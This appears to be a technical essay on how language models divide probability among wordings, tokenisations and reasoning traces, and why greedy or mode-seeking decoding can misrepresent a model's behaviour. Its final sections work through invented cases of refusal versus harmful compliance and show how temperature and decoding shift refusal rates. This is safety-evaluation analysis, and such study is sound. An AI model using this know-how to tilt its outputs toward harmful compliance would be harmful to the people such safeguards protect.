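Stahlberg and Byrne took the empty modes as evidence of a serious fault in translation models. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that the fault lay instead in judging a model by its mode. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, then compared human translations with random samples from the models and with beam search outputs. The samples matched the human translations fairly well in length, word choice and word order. The beam search outputs differed more and were usually too short.

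Eikema and Aziz also measured how thinly the models spread their probability. For each sentence, they drew 1,000 samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. For sentences similar to the training data, the average total was between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the languages, and it was much lower for other kinds of text. They concluded that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary, and recommended choosing a translation based on many samples instead.

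Yoshida and colleagues agree that a bad mode doesn't prove that a model is bad, but they still think search can be useful. They searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, which rules out the empty text. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand that killed four people, the most probable translation of any length was empty, with a probability of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. The empty text was therefore only about five times as probable as a good translation.

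Yoshida and colleagues report that such modes are nearly always fluent and relevant if the required length is long enough. Most of the examples they print support this, but one 10-token mode breaks off after "when we", and one 12-token mode is a correct short translation with a hash sign added at each end to reach the required length. The amount of computation is a bigger limitation. A length requirement lowers $\gamma$, so the search has to follow many more branches, and they stopped at 12 tokens.

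Stahlberg and Byrne's own data offer some support for longer texts. Exact search at the length of the human translation finished on roughly half of their sentences, and on those it scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search. But this requires knowing the right length in advance. At the length beam search had chosen, exact search did no better than beam search.

For longer replies from LLaMA-7B, Yoshida and colleagues used beam search with a second model that estimated whether a partial reply would turn out well. Human judges preferred these replies to those from ordinary beam search in 55.0% of comparisons, and preferred the ordinary ones in 30.5%. This is weaker evidence about the mode because the second model was trained on general quality scores, so it could favour better replies as well as exclude degenerate ones, as Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge.

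Neither side claims that the mode represents what a model usually produces. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) fully agrees with Eikema and Aziz that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but it also examines what causes bad modes and whether search can be useful despite them. The results for fixed lengths suggest that search can be useful, at least for short texts. But fixing the length changes the question, since the most probable 12-token reply isn't the most probable reply overall.

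### When only one exact text counts

Sometimes the probability of one particular string is what matters. Suppose a researcher gives a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly. The model may have memorised the passage even if greedy decoding fails this test.

Suppose the model gives 49 of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.98 each. At the 25th token, it gives the correct token 0.3 and a wrong one 0.6. Greedy decoding takes the wrong token every time, so it never reproduces the passage. Sampling reproduces it with a probability of 0.98⁴⁹ × 0.3, or about 0.11, so twenty samples would include it at least once with a probability of about 91%.

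The greedy continuation may be much less probable than the memorised passage it misses. After the wrong token, the model is no longer following a text it has memorised, so its top tokens are likely to be less probable. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of the remaining 25 steps, the greedy continuation has a probability of 0.6 × 0.98²⁴ × 0.9²⁵, or about 0.027. The memorised passage is about four times as probable. Someone who tests the model only with greedy decoding would therefore conclude that it can't reproduce the passage, even though it does so in 11% of samples.

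### Experiments with power sampling

Sampling from the power distribution favours probable replies without always choosing the most probable one. Karan and Du built an approximate sampler for it. The program has the model write a draft, then picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there on. A more probable rewrite usually replaces the old version, and a less probable one does so only some of the time. The program repeats this ten times for every block of 192 tokens. On a set of mathematics problems, they estimate that this takes almost nine times as many tokens as writing one reply normally.

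Accuracy rose substantially with a power of 4. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on tests of competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |

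On MATH500, power sampling beats ordinary sampling by 25.2 percentage points and low-temperature sampling by 5.8, so lowering the temperature alone gives most of the gain. Across three models and four tests, power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in 11 of 12 comparisons, so its advantage looks real. Karan and Du give no results for greedy decoding.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that the power distribution itself causes these gains. They tested Karan and Du's sampler and two later ones, and found that with realistic amounts of computation, none comes close to the distribution it is meant to sample from. At high powers, Karan and Du's sampler almost never accepted a rewrite unless it was more probable than the text it replaced. They argue that all three samplers effectively search for probable replies, and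 that changing the power makes little difference.

To test this, they wrote a much simpler program. It generates 16 replies at a low temperature, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and replaces the others with copies of them. This is close to beam search with some randomness added. With the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 70.0% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 70.6% for one of the later power samplers and 63.1% for low temperature alone. On GPQA, it did worse than that power sampler with all three models they tried. An even simpler method, which picks the finished reply with the highest average log-probability per token, beat the power sampler on GPQA by less than one point with each model.

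Talwar and colleagues then trained models to produce the power distribution directly. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.4% on MATH500, the best result of any method, and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 35.1% at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, gained little. After this training, the version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training produced replies that were far too short, and Talwar and colleagues report no accuracy for it.

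They explain the collapse by the higher probability of short replies, which the power distribution favours. The approximate samplers avoid the collapse because they never get close enough to that distribution. Karan and Du's figures fit this explanation, since their sampler's replies on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the 600 of ordinary samples. Stahlberg and Byrne had found much the same in translation, where imperfect search helped by missing the most probable output. Sampling at a power of 4 is still far from picking the most probable reply, so the collapse doesn't show what that reply is for this model. It does suggest that a bias towards very short replies persists in models newer than LLaMA-7B, at least before instruction training.

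Whether favouring probable replies helps at all depends on which replies are probable. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive an exact rule for this. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance that a reply from the power distribution with power $\alpha$ is correct. Let $\delta(\alpha)$ be the average log-probability of its correct replies minus that of its incorrect ones, using the model's original probabilities. Then

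$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\,\bigl(1 - P(\alpha)\bigr)\,\delta(\alpha)$$

Raising the power improves accuracy when correct replies are on average more probable than incorrect ones, and lowers it when they are less probable. In a small test on 20 mathematics problems, the best power varied widely between problems. One problem needed a power of 16 for its best result, while another reached perfect accuracy at 2.

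As the power grows without limit, the chance of a correct reply approaches 1 if the most probable reply is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. Suppose a model gives correct answers a total probability of 0.7, divided equally among 70 wordings with 0.01 each, and gives two incorrect replies 0.2 and 0.1. Ordinary sampling is correct 70% of the time. At a power of 2, the correct answers have a total weight of 70 × 0.01² = 0.007 and the incorrect ones 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, so only about 12% of replies are correct. At a power of 4, fewer than one reply in 2,000 is correct.

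## How one meaning's probability is divided among many wordings

The probability of a correct answer in the last example was divided equally among 70 wordings, so an incorrect reply was the most probable sequence. This can happen to any meaning that a model can express in many ways, and a few choices of phrase are enough.

Suppose a reply has ten places where the model can choose between two equally probable phrases, such as "can't" and "cannot", without changing the meaning. If the choices are independent, the reply has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally probable wordings. If the meaning has a total probability of 0.9, each wording has a probability of 0.9/1,024, or about 0.0009. Now suppose a second meaning has a probability of 0.01 and only one wording. That wording is about 11 times as probable as any wording of the first meaning, even though the first meaning is 90 times as probable as the second.

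Greedy decoding may still find the likelier meaning. If the first choice of phrase splits that meaning's probability of 0.9 equally between two opening tokens, each has 0.45, and greedy decoding chooses one of them. If all 1,024 wordings began with different tokens, greedy decoding would choose the rival's first token instead. The most probable sequence is the same in both cases, because a sequence's probability doesn't depend on the order of the choices.

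### The condition for a reversal

The top wording's share, $s_c$, is the probability of the most probable reply in a meaning class $c$, divided by the total for that class. The probability of that reply is therefore the product of the total and the share:

$$\max_{y \in c} p(y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, s_c$$

The most probable sequence belongs to the class with the largest product. Suppose there are two meanings, A and B, and A is more probable. The most probable sequence belongs to B if

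$$p(B \mid x)\, s_B > p(A \mid x)\, s_A, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{s_B}{s_A} > \frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)}$$

In the example, A's total is 90 times B's, but B's share is 1,024 times A's, so the condition holds. With more than two meanings, the product of B's total and share must exceed that of every other meaning.

Since $s_B$ can't be greater than 1, a large enough $s_A$ rules out a reversal. For example, if A has a total probability of 0.9 and B has 0.1, no reversal is possible when A's top wording has at least one ninth of A's probability.

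Each additional choice between two equally probable phrases halves the top wording's share of its meaning's probability. If meaning A is 90 times as probable as meaning B, seven more such choices in A than in B are enough to make B's top wording more probable than A's. If A is 1,000 times as probable, ten are enough. But one phrase is often much more probable than the other. If the model gives the more probable phrase 0.9 at every choice, the top wording keeps nine tenths of its share each time, and B's top wording needs 43 fewer choices than A's to overtake it when A is 90 times as probable. A reply of several paragraphs may well contain that many choices.

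### Shares and entropy

Entropy measures how widely a class spreads its probability over its wordings. Write $q(y)$ for a wording's share of its class, $p(y \mid x)/p(c \mid x)$. The entropy of the class in bits is

$$H_c = -\sum_{y \in c} q(y) \log_2 q(y)$$

Ten choices between equally probable phrases give 10 bits. When all wordings are equally probable, the top wording's share is exactly $2^{-H_c}$. Otherwise it is larger. The entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q(y)$ over the wordings, weighted by their shares, and the top wording has the smallest value of all, so its value can't exceed the average. It follows that $s_c \geq 2^{-H_c}$, and that a reversal requires

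$$H_A > \log_2 \frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)}$$

If A has a total of 0.9 and B has 0.01, A's wording must have more than about 6.5 bits of entropy.

High entropy doesn't guarantee a reversal. Suppose one wording has half of a class's probability and a million others divide the rest equally. The entropy is about 11 bits, and the top wording's share is 0.5. A class of 2,048 equally probable wordings also has an entropy of 11 bits, but each wording's share is about 0.0005. We can use entropy to rule out a reversal, but we need the wordings' shares to confirm one.

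### Surface form competition

Researchers ran into this problem when testing language models on multiple-choice questions. A common method is to compute the probability of each listed option as a continuation of the question and pick the most probable one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that an option also competes with unlisted wordings of the same answer. Their first example is "computer" and "PC". Any probability the model gives to "PC" is unavailable to "computer", even if both are correct and only "computer" is listed.

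A test question in "Surface Form Competition" (Holtzman et al., 2021) asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to words for a bath, but mainly to the more common word "Bathtub", which isn't an option. "Puddle" can then get a higher probability than "Whirlpool bath". When the question is which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A."

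Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing an option's probability by its probability without the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short generic text, usually the end of the question. For "The bar closed because", it is "because". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", but the corrected score is higher for "it was 3 AM", the right answer.

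The reversal condition helps to explain the correction. The numerator is the probability of the option's meaning, given the question, times the option's share of that meaning. The denominator is the same product without the question. If the share is the same in both, it cancels out and leaves $p(c \mid x)/p(c \mid x_{\text{domain}})$, which measures how much the question raises the meaning's probability rather than the probability itself. Suppose the question raises one meaning from 0.3 to 0.6 and another from 0.02 to 0.2. The corrected scores are 2 and 10, so the second meaning scores higher although the first is three times as probable. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) make a similar objection in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, noting that the correction penalises an option that answers many different questions.

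Holtzman and colleagues compared scoring methods on 16 test sets with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. The table gives some results for the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. The third column uses the average log-probability per token, a common adjustment for length.

| Test | Plain probability | Average per token | Corrected score |
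|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction greatly improves results on OpenBookQA but worsens them on ARC Easy and HellaSwag. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many correct answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which the correction penalises. In HellaSwag, they think whether an ending makes sense on its own matters more than how well it fits the text before it.

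Holtzman et al. (2021) also tried to show that competition between wordings causes the errors. They reversed the COPA questions, so that the model scores "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". Since the scored text is always the same, different wordings no longer compete. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed order, the same change made almost no difference.

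Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason why plain probability does worse than the corrected score. Their accuracy figures give this only limited support. Plain and corrected scores have identical accuracy on the reversed questions, but this would be true with or without competition, because the correction divides both options' scores by the same number and so can't change which is higher. A better test is whether plain probability does better on the reversed questions than on the original ones. It improved for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one, and got worse for three, including the largest, which fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed questions read less naturally, which may hide some of the benefit of removing competition.

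### When competition can't change the answer

Wordings outside the list can change the result only if they have enough probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues derive a simple limit. Call the most probable option $\hat{y}$, the second $y_2$ and the set of listed options $L$. In the worst case, all the probability outside the list belongs to other wordings of $y_2$. Competition therefore can't change the answer if

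$$1 - \sum_{y \in L} p(y \mid x) \;<\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(y_2 \mid x)$$

In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", that meaning would have only 0.45. When the remaining probability is large enough to close the gap between the two answers, competition among wordings might have changed the answer, but that probability may also belong to irrelevant text.

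Wiegreffe and colleagues checked how often the condition holds for six models. The table shows the results for four of them on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Each prompt includes one solved example. One format gives the question without answer options. The other lists the options with letters, and the model has to give only the letter.

| Model | Competition can't matter, question only | Competition can't matter, lettered options |
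|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.9% of questions | 78.3% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 2.8% | 88.2% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1.1% | 98.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.8% | 100% |

Listing the options therefore removes most of the possible competition, but it doesn't always make the model more accurate. For OPT 30B, lettered options raised the total probability of the listed answers from 2.5% to 97.9%, but accuracy fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were further trained to follow instructions, were more accurate with prompts that gave the options more probability.

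Accuracy depends on how the options rank against each other, and their total probability can rise without improving the ranking. Wiegreffe and colleagues separated the two effects by showing models the options without the question. On MMLU, this raised the options' total probability from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by about 12.

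Holtzman and colleagues' correction still improved accuracy whenever the prompt didn't list the options. When the prompt did list them, the correction usually lowered the accuracy of the two instruction-trained models above. All these models are old by current standards, but the inequality applies to any model.

### Changing the wording without changing the meaning

A meaning's total probability and the share held by its most probable wording can change independently. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and a second prompt with the same information gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the meaning's total stays at 0.60. "Routine follow-up" has a probability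 of 0.25, so it would become the most probable phrase if a third prompt split the 0.60 equally among three urgent phrases, giving them 0.20 each.

Dixon keeps a separate class for phrases that fit none of the listed meanings, so that their probability is still counted. The total of 0.60 describes what the model is likely to write, not how likely the patient is to need urgent care. Dixon uses further data to turn such totals into estimates about the patient.

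Linguists face a related problem when they use a model's probabilities to test its knowledge of grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain that a sentence can be improbable because its message or its form is unusual. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", since people rarely write about several moons. Hu and colleagues recommend comparing sentences with nearly the same message. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that each message has only one grammatical wording, so two phrasings of the same idea count as two messages.

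Competition between wordings still affects newer tests. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns that this competition can make simple comparisons of probabilities misleading. The paper uses a consistent prompt format to try to reduce the problem, but does not correct the scores.

### Several token sequences for one text

Even one exact wording can correspond to several token sequences. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary with the tokens a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The word "cab" then has four tokenisations: cab, ca + b, c + ab and c + a + b. The probability of a text is the sum over all of them:

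$$p(\text{text} \mid x) = \sum_{v \,\text{spells the text}} p(v \mid x)$$

The number of possible tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenisations of their paper's abstract with Llama 2's vocabulary. They also proved that finding the most probable tokenisation is NP-hard and that summing the probabilities of all tokenisations is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

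Models normally learn from only one tokenisation of each text, called the canonical one. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical tokenisation usually has almost all of the text's probability, but not always. For "tongueless", the model Gemma gave the canonical tokenisation 47.4% of the word's probability and a shorter one 51.8%. For the made-up word "Hypnopaturist", it gave the canonical tokenisation 0.04% and another 99.48%.

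The full sum is infeasible to compute for long texts, so researchers estimate it from random tokenisations. Cao and Rimell argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) that the sum represents a model's ability better than a single tokenisation's probability does. Chirkova and colleagues later estimated the sum for GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model. Using the sum improved the log-probability by less than 0.5% in most cases, but by as much as about 2% for transcribed speeches.

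These percentages apply to logarithms, so even small ones can mean large differences in probability. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, the difference was 0.005 bits per character. Over 1,000 characters this is 5 bits, which makes the text about 32 times as probable as its canonical tokenisation. For transcribed speeches, the same calculation gives a factor of more than a million. Geh and colleagues found no meaningful difference in texts from OpenBookQA, so the gap seems to depend heavily on the kind of text.

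Alternative tokenisations also appear in normal use. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, sent models each request 100 times. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B produced the same German sentence once with 26 tokens and once with 28. Companies usually charge by the token, so prices for identical texts differed by up to 15%. They saw the effect in open and commercial models, and more often in less widely used languages.

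A program that scores only a text's canonical tokenisation therefore leaves out some of the text's probability. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, note that such scores can add up to less than 1 over all texts. They propose ruling out the other tokenisations and rescaling the probabilities of the canonical ones. This preserves the ratios between canonical tokenisations, so the most probable one stays the same. But the original model's most probable token sequence may not spell its most probable text. The reversal condition applies to texts and their tokenisations just as it does to meanings and their wordings.

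### Many reasoning traces for one reply

When a reasoning model answers a request, different reasoning texts, called traces, can end in the same reply, so the reply's probability is again a sum. For a trace $z$ and a final reply $a$, it is

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z, a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes reasoning this way and notes that the sum is hard to compute because there are so many possible traces. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) adds that an answer can be very probable even if every transcript containing it, meaning a trace together with its answer, is improbable. Traces are often much longer than the replies that follow them, so probability can be divided far more finely among traces than among wordings.

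Methods that favour probable transcripts can therefore favour the less probable answer. Suppose 100 equally probable transcripts lead to answer A, with a total probability of 0.6, and a single transcript leads to answer B, with probability 0.4. Squaring the probability of each transcript gives A a weight of 100 × 0.006² = 0.0036 and B a weight of 0.16, so after rescaling A has only about 2%. Squaring each answer's total probability instead gives 0.36 and 0.16, so A has about 69%.

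Arzhantsev and colleagues built a sampler meant to produce the second result. It uses the fact that, for a whole-number power $K$, $m(a \mid x)^K$ is the average of the product $p(a \mid x, z_1) \cdots p(a \mid x, z_K)$ over independently drawn traces. The sampler draws several traces, then writes one answer, favouring tokens that are probable after all of them. On mathematics and programming tests with small Qwen models, it beat power sampling over whole transcripts and was up to 38 times as fast. However, it only approximates the intended distribution. That distribution also combines traces only if they end in exactly the same text, so two wordings of an answer still count separately.

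The sum over traces also differs from the probability that the model gives to the reply when it answers without reasoning. The sum can be larger or smaller, since reasoning may lead the model towards the reply or away from it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) use separate symbols for the two probabilities.

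The probability of a reply can also change greatly while the model is reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines this probability at any point in a reasoning trace as a sum over all the ways the trace could continue. Suppose the model gives a reply a probability of 0.99 after 30% of complete traces and 0.01 after the other 70%. The reply's probability is then 0.304 before any reasoning, but either 0.99 or 0.01 once a trace is complete.

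### What the score of one string can prove

Researchers sometimes write out one reply and compute its probability to see how likely a model is to say something. None of the terms in these sums can be negative, so the result is a lower bound on the probability of the meaning. The same is true of the total for any set $K$ of replies with that meaning:

$$p(c \mid x) \;\geq\; \sum_{y \in K} p(y \mid x), \qquad K \subseteq c$$

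A compliant reply of 1,000 tokens may have a probability of 10⁻²³ even if the model complies almost every time, so a low probability for one such reply is little evidence that the model rarely complies. It is only a lower bound on the probability that the model complies. Adding the probabilities of other compliant replies raises that bound, but usually not by much.

Scoring only the opening of a reply, without the end token, often gives a much higher lower bound on a meaning's probability, because the opening's probability includes every reply that begins that way. The bound is valid only if all those replies have that meaning. For example, a reply that begins "I can't help" may not be a refusal, because it could continue "I can't help admiring this idea" and then carry out the request.

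For a reasoning model, the probability of a trace and a reply together, $p(z, a \mid x)$, is a lower bound on the reply's probability, though usually a tiny one. The probability of the reply given one particular trace isn't a bound. In the example above, it could be 0.99, more than three times the reply's true probability of 0.304. Averaging this conditional probability over many randomly drawn traces gives an estimate of the true value.

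Comparing the probabilities of two strings doesn't show which meaning is more probable. Even if a compliant string is 1,000 times as probable as a refusing one, refusal can still be the more probable meaning if it has enough other wordings. Adding up the probabilities of the known refusals gives a lower bound on the probability of refusal. If that bound is high enough, for example above one half, refusal must be the most probable meaning, but a low bound doesn't show which meaning is most probable.

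## Refusal against compliance: four worked cases

A model can refuse a harmful request most of the time even though its most probable single reply complies, because there are many ways to refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which sorts refusals by form, lists flat ones such as "No." and "I won't write that.", and hesitant ones such as "It looks like I can't comply with your request". Other refusals explain before declining, and some also offer an alternative. If a model uses all of these forms, no single refusal gets much of the probability. A compliant reply with few alternative wordings can then be the most probable reply.

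Here the wordings of a refusal compete with each other in the way Holtzman and colleagues described for the wordings of an answer. The reverse can happen if compliance has many wordings and refusal has only one or two. A later section discusses the empirical question of whether real refusals vary more in wording than compliant replies.

The four cases below are invented. Their total probabilities of compliance, from 0.30 to 0.60, are much higher than a safety-trained model would usually have for a direct harmful request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) repeatedly sampled five such models and found that many requests had a low but nonzero probability of a harmful reply.

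In each case, every reply either refuses or complies. All replies with the same first token have the same meaning, so the first token determines whether the model refuses. Where several wordings are equally probable, it doesn't matter which one greedy decoding picks.

### The four cases

**Case 1.** Refusals have a total probability of 0.70, split equally among 14 wordings, so each has a probability of 0.05. They all begin with "I". The two compliant replies both begin with "Sure" and have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, for a total of 0.30.

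Greedy decoding picks "I", because 0.70 is more than 0.30, and so it refuses. But the more probable compliant reply is the most probable sequence, because its probability of 0.20 is four times that of any refusal. It would still be the most probable with only four equally probable refusals instead of 14, since each would have a probability of 0.175.

**Case 2.** The 16 replies have the same probabilities as in case 1, but the refusals now start with seven different tokens, such as "I", "Sorry", "No" and "Unfortunately". Each of these tokens has a probability of 0.10 and leads to two equally probable refusals.

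"Sure" is now the most probable first token, at 0.30. Greedy decoding takes it and returns the compliant reply, which has a probability of 0.20 and is still the most probable sequence. The model refuses seven times in ten, but someone who tested it once at temperature zero would conclude that it complies, and an exact search for the most probable sequence would give the same result. Splitting the refusals evenly among three openings would have been enough to make greedy decoding comply, since each opening would have a probability of about 0.23.

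**Case 3.** The model has one stock refusal, with a probability of 0.40. Compliant replies have a total probability of 0.60, spread over three openings of 0.20 each. Each opening has ten equally probable wordings, so each compliant reply has a probability of 0.02.

Greedy decoding takes the refusal's first token and returns the refusal. The refusal is also the most probable sequence, 20 times as probable as any compliant reply. The second-best-token test from the second section proves this, because no reply with a different first token can have a probability above 0.20. But 60% of sampled replies comply, so a tester who saw only the greedy reply would wrongly conclude that the model usually refuses.

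**Case 4.** The model has two stock refusals, which start with different tokens and have probabilities of 0.32 and 0.28. It also has four compliant replies, which all start with "Sure" and have a probability of 0.10 each, for a total of 0.40.

Greedy decoding takes "Sure", which has a probability of 0.40, over the refusal's opening, which has 0.32, and returns a compliant reply with a probability of only 0.10. The most probable sequence is the refusal, with a probability of 0.32. Refusal is also the most probable meaning, with a total probability of 0.60. Beam search with a beam size of 2 would find the most probable sequence because it keeps the refusal's opening alongside "Sure".

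| Case | Refusals | Compliant replies | Greedy reply | Most probable sequence | Most probable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 0.05, one opening | 0.20 and 0.10, one opening | Refuses (0.05) | Complies (0.20) | Refusal (0.70) |
| 2 | 14 of 0.05, seven openings | 0.20 and 0.10, one opening | Complies (0.20) | Complies (0.20) | Refusal (0.70) |
| 3 | One of 0.40 | 30 of 0.02, three openings | Refuses (0.40) | Refuses (0.40) | Compliance (0.60) |
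| 4 | 0.32 and 0.28, two openings | Four of 0.10, one opening | Complies (0.10) | Refuses (0.32) | Refusal (0.60) |

Swapping "refusal" and "compliance" in any row gives another possible model. Case 1 then becomes a model that usually complies and whose greedy reply is compliant, but whose most probable sequence is a refusal. Case 4 becomes a model whose greedy reply is a refusal, but whose most probable sequence and most probable meaning are both compliant. The greedy reply and the most probable sequence can therefore each be wrong in either direction, toward safety or toward harm.

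### Wordings and openings

Cases 1 and 2 differ only in which refusals share a first token. This difference changes the greedy reply but not the most probable sequence or the most probable meaning.

In the previous section, the meaning with the largest product of its total and its top wording's share contained the most probable sequence. A similar rule gives the meaning of the greedy reply. Write $o_c$ for the share of a meaning's probability that lies behind its most probable first token. If each first token leads to only one meaning, then

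$$\text{meaning of the greedy reply} = \arg\max_c \; p(c \mid x)\, o_c$$

In case 4, refusal has a total probability of 0.60. Refusals that start with one particular token make up 0.32 of this, so $o_c$ is about 0.53. Compliance has a total of 0.40 and an $o_c$ of 1. Multiplying each total by its $o_c$ gives 0.32 for refusal and 0.40 for compliance, so greedy decoding produces a compliant reply. The top wording's share of the total is also about 0.53 for refusal, but only 0.25 for compliance. Multiplying the totals by these shares gives 0.32 and 0.10, so the most probable sequence is a refusal.

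There is some evidence that refusals share openings more than compliant replies do. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that, on questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B began the large majority of its refusals with the token "I", but almost none of its compliant replies. Its compliant replies most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%).

Suppose this model complied with a request 60% of the time, and "The" opened 31.2% of the compliant replies. "The" would then have a probability of about 19%. If most of the other 40% were refusals beginning with "I", greedy decoding would refuse, as in case 3. However, the percentages combine replies to many questions. Compliant replies to a single question may share an opening much more often, which would make greedy decoding more likely to comply.

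### Branches after the first token

Greedy decoding can miss the more probable meaning even when every reply shares a first token. Suppose every reply in case 2 had an extra "I" at the front. The model would give "I" a probability of 1, and the choice between complying and refusing would move to the second token. A compliant continuation such as "can" would have a probability of 0.30, while seven refusing continuations, such as "can't", "won't" and "refuse", would have 0.10 each. Greedy decoding would still select the compliant continuation, although the refusals have a total probability of 0.70.

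Refusals can also come much later in a reply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) includes instructions for finding the first explicit refusal anywhere in a reply, with the example "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews". The refusal is hard to predict from the opening of such a reply.

With late refusals, greedy decoding can comply even if the model almost always refuses when sampled. Suppose a compliant reply has ten points at which the model continues with probability 0.51 and turns to a refusal with probability 0.49. Greedy decoding continues every time. A sampled reply gets past all ten points with probability 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.0012, so the model refuses in more than 99.8% of samples. Here a reply counts as a refusal even if the model writes several sentences, harmful or not, before it declines. A stricter classification might put some of those replies in a separate class.

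*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar problem with a tree of possible replies. The greedy path ends in a refusal, but harmful replies on other branches have a total probability of 0.28, close to the compliance total in case 1. A test that generates only the greedy reply would mark the request as safe.

Their harmful total is the summed probability of all replies, up to a length limit, that an automatic judge labels harmful. To keep the tree of possible replies small, their method follows only the more probable tokens at each step. It doesn't rescale the probabilities of the branches it keeps, so the result can't exceed the full harmful total.

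### What happens as the temperature falls

Lowering the temperature can make refusals either more or less common. In the four cases, the first token determines whether the reply is a refusal, so its probabilities are enough to calculate how often the model refuses.

| Case | Refusals at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.25 | At zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 44% | 8% | 0% |
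| 3 | 40% | 57% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 53% | 39% | 0% |

In case 2, a temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities. The seven refusing tokens then have a combined weight of 7 × 0.10² = 0.07 and "Sure" has a weight of 0.30² = 0.09, so the model complies more often than it refuses. The same is true at any temperature below about 0.56.

The power distribution gives the same result in cases 1 and 2 because it doesn't depend on how the replies begin. With a power of 2, the refusals have a total weight of 14 × 0.05² = 0.035 and the compliant replies have 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.05, so the model would refuse about 41% of the time. In case 1, lowering the temperature makes the model refuse more often, while raising the power makes it comply more often.

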